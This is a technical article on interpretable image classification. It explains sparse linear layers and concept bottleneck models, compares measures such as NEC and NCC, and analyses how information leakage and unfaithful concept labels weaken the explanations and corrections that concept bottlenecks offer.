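The dense layer is still right more than half the time without its ten most important features, so a list of those ten can't fully explain its predictions. The sparse layer's predictions depend mostly on its top ten features.

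The sparse layer was also easier for people to understand. In 1,000 tasks for each layer, crowd workers saw synthetic images illustrating five features that the layer used for some class, along with their weights. Without knowing the class, they had to pick which of three photographs the model would consider the best match. They chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. They also did better with the sparse layer when the right photograph showed an object of a different class, so they weren't just recognising the object. But five features reveal more of the sparse layer's decision, because it used an average of 39 per class while the dense layer used 2,048. Wong and colleagues had also trained the network to resist small changes to its input, which makes its features easier to illustrate.

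Another experiment suggests that a sparse layer can reveal flaws in the original model. Wong and colleagues examined a comment classifier that other researchers had retrained so that it would not treat mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer's features suggested that the retraining had overcorrected, so that the classifier now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify them as non-toxic in 74.4% of cases and the original dense version do so in 62.2%, although the problem had not been obvious from the dense version's weights.

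### The number of effective concepts

Bottlenecks are hard to compare if one uses five concepts per class and another uses five hundred. Srivastava and colleagues therefore define the *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the number of non-zero weights in the label predictor divided by the number of classes, so 1,000 non-zero weights and 200 classes give an NEC of 5. To reach a given NEC, the method starts from the closest point on the regularisation path and deletes the smallest remaining weights until the count is exact. NEC is an average, so at an NEC of 5 some classes can have more than five concepts, though in a bird model trained this way most had about five.

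A model can also reach an NEC of 5 by having only five concepts and using all of them for every class. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with LM4CV, a bottleneck designed to have a small set of concepts, and it classified only 3.6% of the birds correctly. Accuracy is far higher when each species has its own selection of concepts from a longer list.

### How well random concepts do

Limiting NEC also makes accuracy a better test of the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with enough concepts, a label predictor can do as well with a random concept layer as with the network's own features. Suppose the network has two features, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" take the values a + 2b and 3a − b. The label predictor can recover the first feature exactly, because

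a = [ (a + 2b) + 2·(3a − b) ] / 7

If the network has *d* features and the concept layer has *k* random mixtures of them, the bound on the expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it is zero when *k* equals *d*. But recovering a feature this way requires using many mixtures at once, which a small NEC rules out.

Experiments with untrained concept layers support this. On CIFAR-10, random concepts came close to the best accuracy when NEC was large. The next table gives their accuracy at an NEC of 5 and their average accuracy over six NEC values from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own model, uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible in each training image.

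| Images | Underlying network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

A limit of five concepts per class is not always strict enough to stop random concepts from performing well. In the last row, they identify 68.9% of the birds, 15 points more than LF-CBM. This is probably because this ResNet-18 had already been trained to tell the same 200 species apart, so even a random mixture of its features contains a lot of information about the species. An accuracy of 70% on this dataset would therefore be little evidence that a model's concepts mean anything.

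Another explanation for VLG-CBM's lead over random concepts is the way it labels images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained it with random phrases such as "bird pizza" in place of its concept names for birds. The model was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, even when each prediction used only one or two concepts. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species and runs the detector only on photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the crow, only crows can receive that label, so a neuron that learns the label learns to recognise crows. When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names, and the real names did only slightly better when few concepts were allowed.

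These two controls reveal different problems. An untrained concept layer shows how much the label predictor can extract from the network's features by itself, while random names show how much information the training labels leak. A small NEC helps with the first problem but did not help with the second.

### Choosing concepts for each image

NEC limits how many concepts each class can use, but a person reading an explanation only needs the list for one image to be short. De Santis and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's pineapple class, which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. The class may need many concepts, although each photograph needs only a few. NEC is especially restrictive when there are few classes, since three classes with an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total.

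Their alternative, the *number of contributing concepts* or NCC, counts the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score for an image. A concept's contribution is its value times its weight, ignoring the sign. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10, and it takes the first three to pass 9.5, so the count is 3. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. The other concepts still affect the score and could determine the answer in a close decision.

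Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, build the selection into the model. For each image, CLIP gives a similarity sₘ to every concept *m*, and a gate zₘ decides whether the concept takes part. The score of class *r* is

Σ wᵣₘ · zₘ · sₘ, summed over all concepts

The gate is a *Bernoulli* variable, which here is 1 with probability σ(e · vₘ) and 0 otherwise, where e is CLIP's vector for the image and vₘ is a vector the model learns for the concept. Training penalizes gates whose probability differs from 0.0001. With Panousis and colleagues' settings, a gate that is certain to be open adds about 0.0009 to the loss for that image, so a concept has to reduce the prediction loss by more than this to be worth including.

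These gates work much like the masks in a circuit search. Both methods multiply parts by random numbers during training, penalize each open gate, and use a continuous approximation so that gradient descent can adjust the probability that each gate is open. But a circuit's mask has one fixed entry per part and so gives one explanation for the whole task, whereas these gates depend on the image and give a separate explanation for each one.

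Using the larger of two versions of CLIP, Panousis and colleagues got these results:

| Images | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates | Concepts available | Average number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 128 | 2 |
| Birds | 75.1% | 79.5% | 211 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 79.3% | 4,505 | 314 |

The gates removed most concepts and still improved accuracy. But 314 concepts are too many to read, and the improvement may not come from choosing relevant ones. Each gate takes the whole image vector as input and is trained only on the class labels, so nothing forces the gate for "hooked beak" to open when a hooked beak is visible. It could open for crows instead, and the pattern of open gates would then help to identify the species regardless of the concepts' names. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the same kind of model to detect AI-generated images,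 and checks how much the selected concepts change with the random seed, vocabulary and penalty strength.

Another way to select concepts for an image is to apply the L1 penalty to the concept values instead of the weights. SpLiCE, a 2024 method, looks for a few concepts whose text vectors add up to CLIP's vector for the image. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it, SpLiCE minimises

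‖a − D·c‖² + λ · Σ|cₘ|

where a is the image's vector, the columns of D are the concepts' text vectors, and c holds the concept values. SpLiCE describes what CLIP represents and is not itself a classifier. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) lists conditions under which such a decomposition makes sense, including that an image involves few concepts and that CLIP gives matching images and texts the same vector. The paper reports that the second condition doesn't fully hold and corrects for this before decomposing an image.

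### Concepts from autoencoder features

All the methods so far begin with a list of names, which may omit concepts the network uses or include ones it can't detect. De Santis and colleagues found that a language model had generated the concept "warm to the touch" for a dataset of skin lesions. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can instead find the network's features first and name them afterwards. DN-CBM did this in 2024 by using an autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck and giving each feature the name whose CLIP text vector was closest to the feature's own vector, so it works only with CLIP.

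De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, works with other image classifiers:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and discard features that are rarely active.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. Merge features whose names mean the same thing.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 to mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images.
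4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, then a label predictor with the elastic net.

The third step is there because a feature's name may be wrong, in which case the autoencoder's value for that feature might measure something else. The new concept layer at least learns from judgements about the named concept, though these are imperfect. In a test on the bird dataset's attributes, GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels 69.5% of the time when it was given 25 images at once and 74.0% when it was given one at a time. The human labels are also noisy, so the true error rate is unclear. Marking ImageNet's images one by one would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250.

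The accuracies below are for an NCC of 5. "VLG-CBM, all images" is the version without species-specific labelling, and the DN-CBM column shows the better of its two versions.

| Images | Ordinary network | LF-CBM | DN-CBM | VLG-CBM, all images | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 43.9% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 60.2% | not run | 72.2% |

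M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points compared with the ordinary network, much less than the others. Its explanations can also be used to locate errors. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

De Santis and colleagues also trained M-CBM with random names. On birds, the random names scored far above chance even at low NCC. The real names gave better accuracy when NCC was between 3 and 5, but the random names did about as well from about 10 upwards, so only the sparsest versions of M-CBM provide evidence that its names matter.

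In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use autoencoder features as concepts and select among them separately for each image. They have a multimodal model name the features of a CLIP autoencoder and reject names that describe the background or something not visible. They then approximate each image's CLIP vector as a sum of a few of the accepted concepts' text vectors, discard the remainder, and classify the image from the sum. Accuracy averaged 87.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's full vector. The small loss shows that the sum preserves the information needed for classification, but it is weak evidence that the names are correct, because enough unrelated vectors could also reproduce an image's vector.

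Autoencoders may also miss concepts that people want. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. It lacked 27% of the concepts on one list written for ImageNet and 45% of those on another. The researchers also scored how well each feature matched a name and how well it could steer a vision-language model. To score steering, they turned the feature up while the model processed a blank image, then compared the model's one-word description of the image with the feature's name.

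About 39% of the features were above average on the first score and 44% on the second. If the scores were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both; the actual figure was 19%. A feature with a clear name is therefore only slightly more likely than other features to influence the output as its name suggests.

Kulkarni and colleagues responded by deleting the features with the lowest combined scores and training a small concept bottleneck alongside the rest, using concepts from a list the user supplies. This improved the match with names by 32% and steering by 14.5% on average. Some of the gain is automatic, because deleting the lowest-scoring features raises the average score.

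## Whether concept bottlenecks mean what their labels say

A bottleneck that uses five concepts per prediction is easy to read, but the reader still has to trust that the value labelled "red wing" measures whether the wing is red. Leakage can make this untrue even when every concept prediction counts as correct.

### How a correct value can leak

Suppose that a concept is present in every photograph of two bird species, A and B. The encoder gives it a value of 0.9 for species A and 0.8 for species B. Anyone who reads values above 0.5 as "present" will find no mistakes. The label predictor, however, scores species A by

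40 · (ĉ − 0.85)

and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability:

| Photograph | Concept value | Score for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 2 | 88% |
| Species B | 0.8 | −2 | 12% |
| Either species, after correction | 1 | 6 | 99.8% |

The model classifies every bird correctly using a concept whose true value is 1 for both species. If a birdwatcher sets the concept to 1, the model classifies every bird as species A. With equal numbers of each species, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

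Joint training can reward this arrangement, and a larger λ reduces the distortion but doesn't necessarily remove it. For example, the encoder could output 0.99 and 0.98 instead, and a predictor that computes 400 · (ĉ − 0.985) would give the same scores of 2 and −2.

### One concept that does the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study and trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received the radiologists' true value of the same concept. The figures are root-mean-square errors in the arthritis grade:

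| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model with one concept was far more accurate than a predictor given the concept's true value, so the joint model's value for that concept must have contained other information about the grade. The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten.

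The sequential models, whose encoders never saw the grade during training, did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the tenth. This is probably because a predicted value can fall between the radiologists' whole-number scores and so describe the joint more finely. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing, also in 2021, that continuous concept values let a label predictor use information about the answer or about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, but in the X-ray experiment, at least, the joint models leaked much more.

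### Which pixels a concept depends on

The 2021 study also examined which parts of a photograph affect each concept value, using *saliency maps*. These maps use gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel influences a chosen output. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and three saliency methods failed to highlight the leg for "leg color".

This happened with independent training too, which doesn't reward the encoder for including extra information about the answer in the concepts. A plausible explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes, so an encoder that recognises the species by its head can predict the leg colour without using the legs. Its predictions would be accurate on the test photographs but wrong for a bird with unusually coloured legs.

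The researchers suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps alone are weak evidence. A more direct test would be to cover or recolour the legs and see whether the value changes. Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2025 study by Raman and colleagues as evidence that concept representations may not depend on the region where the concept appears.

### Measuring leakage in bits

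Concept accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, one with a weight of 0.1 on the concept loss and the other with a weight of 0.01. Both predicted all the concepts and all the answers correctly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained with the 0.1 weight still got every answer right, but the other model's accuracy fell to about 33%.

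They therefore measure leakage with *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. If H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, the *concepts-task leakage* of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

The subtraction matters because a good concept should provide some information about the answer. In the example with two species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is always 1, so it provides no information about the species, while the predicted value identifies the species completely. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. If the true concept provided 0.2 bits and the predicted value 0.7, the leakage would be 0.5.

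A second score, *interconcept leakage*, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)) )

It is positive when, for instance, the "black body" value predicts the "hooked beak" value better than black bodies actually predict hooked beaks. This redundancy can help a model recover from a badly predicted concept by using the others.

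Parisini and colleagues compared both scores with the accuracy that models lost when all their concepts were corrected. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation with concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for coloured solids and was always statistically significant. For interconcept leakage, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five cases. An older score had a correlation of only −0.06 on the skin lesions. At a correlation of 0.49, leakage accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how models respond to corrections, so the scores are useful for comparing models but can't replace correcting the concepts and measuring the change in accuracy.

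Both scores also miss information that only a combination of concepts reveals. Suppose two concepts are present in every bird, and the encoder gives each a value of 0.8 or 0.9. The two values match for species A and differ for species B. If all four combinations are equally common, neither value alone helps predict the species or the other value. Both scores are then zero, although the two values together identify the species of every bird. Parisini and colleagues regard such higher-order effects as generally less important.

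### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues used these scores to identify four conditions that increase leakage. One is a low weight, λ, on the concept loss. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When λ was above roughly 10, models sometimes failed to learn the task, and in some cases leakage rose again.

Another cause of leakage is a format that can hold more information than the concept requires. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Models that passed unbounded logits to the label predictor leaked more than models that passed probabilities, even at high λ.

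Missing concepts also lead to leakage. The researchers removed some of the concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly erase them.

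The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Suppose that the answer is A when exactly one of two concepts is present. A single linear layer can't compute this from the true values, but it can if the encoder distorts them:

| Concepts present | Encoder's values | Sum | Answer if sum is below 0.7 | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | B, correct | A, wrong |
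| First only | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | A, correct | B, wrong |
| Second only | 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | A, correct | B, wrong |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | B, correct | B, correct |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, but correcting the concepts makes three of the four answers wrong. When Parisini and colleagues changed their tasks so that a linear layer was no longer enough, leakage increased in 7 of 9 cases. This complicates the previous section's preference for sparse linear predictors, because keeping the predictor simple can move the complexity into the concept values.

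### Concepts learned from other images

A post-hoc bottleneck adds concepts to a network that someone has already trained, often without concept labels for the task's own images. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call its concept layer faithful if it minimises

E[ L( ĉ(x), c ) ], averaged over images x from the task itself

where L measures the error between the predicted and true concepts. The definition ignores the label predictor. It also asks only for the best concept layer available, so a layer could satisfy it and still be inaccurate if the network's activations lack the necessary information.

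They tested several ways of obtaining concepts on artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square. There are 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture, so guessing gives an accuracy of 2.8%. For each concept layer they tried two label predictors, one that learned from the layer's own values and an ideal one that applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into answers:

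| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned predictor | Ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

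The second row shows the danger of learning concepts from a different set of images. The concept layer was 98% accurate on the abstract patterns themselves, but the direction that separates striped patterns from others does not separate striped squares as well, even though "striped" means the same thing in both sets. The learned predictor hides this problem because it can adapt to whatever the concept values mean, as it can with random concepts.

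High concept accuracy can also hide missed concepts. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture, and a layer that usually predicts "absent" will usually be right. This probably explains why the Grounding DINO model got 85% of concepts right but was still almost useless to the ideal predictor. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed concepts that were present.

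Without concept labels for the task, one can still check how different the two sets of images are. The researchers train a classifier to tell the sets apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is d = 2(1 − 2ε), and, apart from two terms that they treat as constant or negligible,

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the other images + ½·d

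When the sets are indistinguishable, the error rate ε is 0.5 and the distance d is 0. When ε is 5%, ½·d is 0.9. An average error can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees practically nothing. The distance works better as a warning sign. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was over 0.9 between sets of artificial images, and over 0.85 between bird photographs and a general collection of labelled images.

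### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

Other post-hoc methods avoid foreign images by having a model label the task's own. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that what matters then is whether the errors follow a pattern. If c̃ is the automatic label and h the network's activation, training on these labels gives a faithful linear concept layer when

E[ (c̃ − c) · h ] = 0

for every concept and every entry of h. Errors unrelated to the activations cancel out. But if the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors coincide with the features for water, and the concept layer learns "water" under the name "boat".

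Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels don't quite meet this condition. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a concept that is present has an average label of 0.75 and one that is absent has 0.25. The predicted values move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it, which is why accuracy in the table was still 98%.

The researchers suggest choosing the labelling model whose errors correlate least with the activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO. But the differences are small, and the ideal predictor performed far worse with Grounding DINO than with either of the others. Calculating these correlations also requires true concept labels, which post-hoc methods are meant to do without.

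### Unfaithful without leakage, and the reverse

Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. For example, an encoder might detect reeds instead of red wings and round its answer to 0 or 1. A label predictor trained separately on true concepts would treat this value as it treats the true red-wing concept, so it would exploit no hidden information, even though the value indicates reeds.

Conversely, a well-calibrated encoder can leak information about the species. Suppose species B usually folds its wings, which makes their colour hard to see. The encoder might assign "red wing" a probability of 0.95 for species A and 0.7 for species B. Both probabilities are right given the photographs, but a label predictor can use the difference to recognise the species.

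Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar separation. The concept layer trained on the task's own images made no measurable concept errors, but its learned predictor had a leakage score of 0.56, where 0 means no leakage. The layer trained on abstract patterns had a concept error of 0.49 and a lower leakage score of 0.41, so choosing the model with less leakage would have meant choosing the one with less faithful concepts. They also report zero leakage for the ideal predictor with every concept layer, but that follows from how the score is defined.

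### Rounding the concepts

The strictest remedy for leakage combines independent training with hard concept values, rounded to 0 or 1. In the first example, both species would get a 1, and the model could no longer tell them apart. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models on every dataset they tried. Rounding alone would not be enough, because joint training could still set a concept to 1 for the wrong species.

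Preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which should leak very little even though it used probabilities, identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with a side channel for other information identified 73.3%. Missing concepts may not account for the whole gap. Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given the true values for a reduced list of the same size could still identify about 84% of the birds, so many of the independent model's mistakes may come from mispredicted concepts.

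Parisini and colleagues recommend training a predictor on the true concepts before building a bottleneck. If even a complex predictor does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. If only a linear predictor does badly, the linear predictor is too simple.

### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau and colleagues tried to reduce leakage without rounding. They add a third term to the joint training loss,

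[ ( I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ) / H(y) ]²

which is concepts-task leakage, squared instead of cut off at zero. It therefore also penalises concept values that carry too little information about the answer. To make it usable with gradient descent, they estimate the mutual information from smooth curves fitted to the concept values. The term's weight rises gradually during training so that it doesn't interfere while the model is first learning the concepts.

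Their other change is a more flexible label predictor. Instead of multiplying each concept by a weight, it passes each one through a learned curve and adds up the results. A person can still plot the curve for "athletic performance" and see how it affects the score for "Sports". On news articles with photographs, accuracy stayed at about 98% with either change:

| Change | Concept error | Concepts-task leakage |
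|---|---|---|
| Curves instead of weights | 0.220 → 0.107 | 0.208 → 0.145 |
| Added leakage penalty | 0.170 → 0.158 | 0.279 → 0.075 |

Even with the curves, the predictor is still too simple for the example in which exactly one of two concepts must be present. It adds up a separate contribution from each concept, so the effect of one can't depend on the other.

The next table compares the full method with two alternatives. CT-CBM uses a side channel during training and then removes it. The bird task has 15 species, and leakage is in brackets:

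| Task and underlying network | No bottleneck | Independent | CT-CBM | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, smaller CLIP | 90.6% | 86.6% (0.028) | 91.0% (0.244) | 90.6% (0.005) |
| Birds, smaller CLIP | 91.3% | 66.2% (0.032) | 70.2% (0.029) | 79.3% (0.026) |
| Birds, larger CLIP | 95.8% | 72.3% (0.025) | 77.8% (0.065) | 85.3% (0.045) |

On news topics, the method removed almost all the measured leakage without reducing accuracy. On birds, it was more accurate than the other bottlenecks but 10 to 12 points less accurate than the ordinary network. With the larger CLIP, the independent model leaked less and had a much lower concept error, 0.081 against 0.273. CT-CBM's high leakage on news topics suggests that a temporary side channel does not reliably keep extra information out of the concepts.

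A good score on a measure is less convincing when the model was trained to improve that score. Interconcept leakage also fell, though, and the penalty did not target it, which provides some independent support. A more serious limitation is that the concept labels came from similarity scores, not from people. The penalty compares the predicted concepts with these labels, so any information about the answer that the labels already contain does not count as leakage.

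### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. A classifier whose list lacks "scales", for instance, will struggle to recognise reptiles. If R is the extra information in the bottleneck, C the true concepts, X the input and Y the answer, *benign leakage* should satisfy two conditions:

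- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so R supplies everything about the answer that the input contains and the concepts omit.
- *Localisation*: what each concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the bottleneck that a person changes when correcting it.

To repair the first example, let the concept be 1 for both species, and let a separate unit r be 1 for species A and −1 for species B. If the score for A is 2·r, the model is as accurate as before, and setting the concept to 1 does no harm.

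To encourage such solutions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the error in the answer after every concept has its true value:

E[ L_Y( f( g(x) with all concepts set to c ), y ) ]

The other parts of the bottleneck keep the values that the encoder gave them. Under certain assumptions, including that interventions are already localised, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but the paper suggests that it arises because gradient descent favours simple solutions, and using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

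The model that identified 73.3% of the birds used this term. Its bottleneck had 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, yet it predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model did. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts as in the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the term. Two independent models trained with different random seeds shared 4.5 of the five.

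These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, though they are less persuasive about explanations. Comparing the largest weights shows that the two models rank concepts similarly, but not how much of a prediction the concepts account for. For example, if five concepts contribute 1 each and 500 other units contribute 0.02 each, the concepts have the largest individual contributions even though the other units together contribute twice as much.

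Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining an answer with getting it right. The listed concepts do explain why a model without leakage gave its answer, though they may not be enough to find the right one. In the repaired example, by contrast, the model calls a bird an A because of r, and the displayed concept plays no part. This may be acceptable if the goal is an accurate model that people can correct, and a separate channel for r is better than hiding it inside the concept. But someone checking the reasons for a cancer treatment may need to know the undisclosed part.

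The paper acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken corrections when new inputs differ from the training data and can help a model learn misleading shortcuts. It sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks.

### What a successful correction proves

If correcting a concept improves the answer, the label predictor responds usefully to that concept. Corrections could not improve the answer in Koh and colleagues' comparison networks, which predict concepts and answers side by side. But a correction overwrites the encoder's value, so an improved answer is little evidence of what that value meant beforehand. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept removes the encoder's contribution, so an encoder that produced random numbers would give the same final accuracy.

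In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, an ordinary network learned the bird task without any loss for predicting concepts. During training, 22 of its neurons received true concept values in some of the runs, through the new loss term. Afterwards, supplying true concepts improved its answers. The neurons' own values also partly reflected the concepts. A bird with an attribute had a higher value than a bird without it in 81% of random pairs, compared with 94% for a trained bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga sees this as support for localisation. The result also means that a network can respond well to corrections while its own concept values are a considerably poorer guide to the image.

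Concept embedding models can pass for another reason. They hold two vectors for each concept, and correcting a concept selects the vector that matches its true value. Parisini and colleagues found that on a bird dataset and an artificial one, the matching vector contained more information about the answer than the other vector did, which they call *alignment leakage*. A correction can then improve the answer by selecting a more informative vector, whatever the concept contributes. The effect was stronger where training had included more interventions, though they did not find it on their other three datasets.

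Correcting only some concepts can make answers worse even without leakage, although Parisini and colleagues treat any such decline as certain evidence of it. Two concept errors may cancel each other, so fixing only one turns a right answer into a wrong one. A predictor may also respond badly to a corrected value because it differs from the training inputs, even if those inputs carried no extra information. In Moreau and colleagues' test on news articles, only their own model improved consistently as they corrected more concepts. CT-CBM got worse, as its high leakage would suggest, but the independent model also declined slightly after some initial improvement.

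A more revealing experiment is to "correct" concepts that the model already predicts correctly. Moving a value from 0.8 to 1 adds no information about whether the concept is present, so the model's answer should rarely change. In the example with two species, it changes for every bird of species B.
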